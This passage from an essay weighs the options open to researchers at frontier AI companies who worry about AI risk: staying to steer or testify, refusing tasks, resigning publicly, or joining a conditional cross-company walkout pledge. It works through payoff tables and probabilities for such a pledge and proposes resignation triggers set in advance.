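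| Acting together | Trust among people at rival companies | Exposure, or a walkout that too few people join |

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months arguing internally against a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's models without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it on to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Google signed the deal in April 2026. Turner learned of it from a group chat and left on 9 June. Several other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

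Turner had wanted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. The final terms included no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean didn't. This is weak evidence, since Google might have ignored the threat. But Turner asks a good question of people who say they are staying to steer the company: "What steering?" Someone who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision that went differently because of her.

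Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, have spoken publicly about the risks while staying at the company. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger confirmed that colleagues really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Staff who stay can keep reporting what they see, and officials can question them, but listeners will ask why they are still there. Marks answered that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This explains the companies' conduct better than it justifies an employee's decision to stay.

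A researcher can also refuse a task, such as work on a launch, without resigning. This keeps her from doing what she thinks is wrong and tests whether her managers value her. A junior engineer can probably do this only once or twice. A researcher could instead leave for an outside evaluator. One participant in the debate gave the example of Joe Benton, who publicly supported Coxon's account while at Anthropic and then joined METR.

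### What have resignations achieved?

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Vox the following month that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares after OpenAI dropped such agreements. That change is probably the clearest result of any of the resignations, and it helped everyone who left later. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August. The departures don't seem to have slowed the company's development of new models.

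A departure can still tell outsiders something. Lawfare argued in 2024 that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world for someone worried about AI to work, because it had the best models to study. People who gave that up presumably had strong reasons, but outsiders need to know what they were. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" and wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took the letter as a hint that Anthropic had drifted from its principles, while Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he hadn't specified why he was leaving. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week in a newspaper essay that compared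 the company's mistakes with Facebook's. An official who read both the letter and the essay could reasonably have been unsure what Sharma and Hitzig wanted done.

In a statement reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and says that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He had worked on pretraining for three years, but only four months of that was at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared it would cut corners under pressure. He gave up Anthropic shares that were two months from vesting, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

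His post had more than 100 million views within days. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, drew 6.1 million views with a very similar warning when he left in 2024, and Sharma drew about one million. Within about 48 hours of his post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

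Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so Coxon's audience was already suspicious of the industry. A belief can also spread because people hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was more credible than Leike. The public support from Hubinger and Marks gave people a better reason to believe Coxon.

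It is harder to tell whether Coxon changed what companies did. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the surge of public attention both to his post and to the chief executives who called for a slowdown a few days later. But OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for voluntary slowdowns shortly before the post appeared, and Amodei did not list the resignation among his reasons for wanting to slow down. A researcher considering leaving can't count on the kind of response Coxon got, and should have a reason to go that would still be good if hardly anyone noticed.

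### A promise to walk out together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company signed the same promise. They could do this without resigning, by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The organisers would keep the signatories' names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. Before choosing *N* and *K*, they would survey staff to find out whether anyone would accept such terms.

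Suppose a stoppage at a small company works only if ten researchers take part, and exactly ten are willing. Each values a successful stoppage at 20 and would lose 5 by taking part, but anyone who joins a failed stoppage loses 30. One of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the other nine will take part.

| Her choice | If the other nine act | If they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
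| Walk out without a pledge | 15 | −30 | −7.5 |
| Sign a pledge that needs ten signatures | 15 | 0 | +7.5 |

She can safely sign the pledge first, because her signature commits her to nothing until the other nine have signed. This removes the obstacle in the earlier example, where 100 researchers were each waiting for colleagues to speak.

But people who sign may not walk out. Suppose all ten sign, and each is 95% likely to keep the promise. The chance that her nine colleagues all do so is only 63%, so walking out with them is worth about −1.6 to her on average. If twelve people had signed and ten were still enough, the chance of success would be 98%. The organisers should therefore ask for more signatures than they need. Even then, some people may leave the walkout to others, since anyone who isn't needed can benefit from it without making the sacrifice.

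Requiring signatures at every company makes success much less likely. The proposal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of getting enough signatures, all of them would do so only 21% of the time. If the two Chinese companies each had a 10% chance instead, because the government may punish staff who sign, the overall chance would fall to about 0.3%. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise it to 33%, but they could then keep working during the stoppage. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, which would make a year-long stoppage without them very risky.

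The organisers would also have to check, without alerting the employer, that each signatory worked at a frontier company, and the proposal admits that no method is free of risk. If there were a leak, people could lose their jobs, and foreign staff could also lose their visas. The proposal argues that even a failed pledge would help the case for regulation, by showing that researchers won't restrain the industry themselves. That seems optimistic, because companies could just as easily cite a public count of 12 signatures as proof that their staff aren't worried.

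A strike at one company would be easier to organise, though it wouldn't stop the company's rivals. Staff could threaten to stop work unless managers met a specific demand, such as admitting outside evaluators or supporting a treaty. Managers could end the dispute by agreeing, whereas the pledge includes no demand for them to meet.

### Does a researcher's leverage run out?

A company can ignore researchers' threats to stop work if AI can do the work instead. One participant in the debate after the July incident thought staff had between three months and two years before their threats became worthless. The person who proposed the pledge thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that this might be changing. Amodei's account of AI doing more and more of the work of building its successors supports that concern. But companies still recruit researchers and pay them very well,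 so researchers haven't lost their leverage yet.

If AI is likely to make a researcher's labour less valuable, that is a good reason to organise a pledge or a strike soon, but a weaker reason for one person to resign soon, because her testimony would keep its value. If AI systems did most of the research at a frontier company, the few people who could still see what was going on would be more important as witnesses. For this reason, even someone who favoured leaving wanted a few people to stay so that they could blow the whistle later. A person who stays for this reason should decide beforehand what would make her speak, since she is no use as a witness if she never does.

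### Deciding in advance

Gradual change is hard to notice from the inside. One participant in an online discussion described a friend who had concluded, after much thought, that their work at OpenAI was good for alignment. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed. A researcher can guard against this by writing down, preferably before she starts the job, what would make her leave.

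| Trigger | A version that she could check | What wouldn't count |
|---|---|---|
| A concealed incident | Managers know that a model has harmed outsiders and have told neither them nor a regulator within 30 days | A short delay while investigators find out what happened |
| A ban on honest speech | She may not say, in her own name, which policy she would prefer | A rule against revealing trade secrets |
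| A broken commitment | The company weakens a named safeguard because it can't meet it | A change that outside experts consider at least as safe |

People have left over restrictions on what they could say. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. Carlsmith has warned that he might leave Anthropic for this reason, which is close to setting a trigger in advance. Broken commitments are harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. That would meet the condition in the table for someone who had joined because of the promise, but an employee who thought that a company stopping on its own would only help its rivals might have welcomed the change.

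The best argument for a researcher committing in advance to a trigger for refusing to go on or leaving is that she will otherwise have to decide at a bad time, when she likes her colleagues, her shares are about to vest and her project is nearly finished. If she is hard to replace, a trigger that managers know about may also deter them from setting it off. But nobody can foresee every situation. A researcher who discovers a concealed incident may do more good by staying long enough to collect evidence and report it to the authorities than by leaving the same day. A company can also avoid a precisely worded trigger while doing something just as bad.

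In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and other senior staff at Google pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They stayed when Google signed the Pentagon deal, and Turner concluded that pledges of conscience "often vaporize on contact with power". But their pledge did not say what they would do if their employer acted against it. He thinks people in that position can honestly explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit.

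The same rule would suit a resignation trigger, because it allows for surprises without letting them pass unnoticed. A researcher could give her list of triggers to two people outside the company, at least one of whom disagrees with her about AI. If a trigger occurred, she would have 60 days to report it through the proper channels and write down why she should stay, leaving out anything confidential. She would resign unless her reasons convinced both people.
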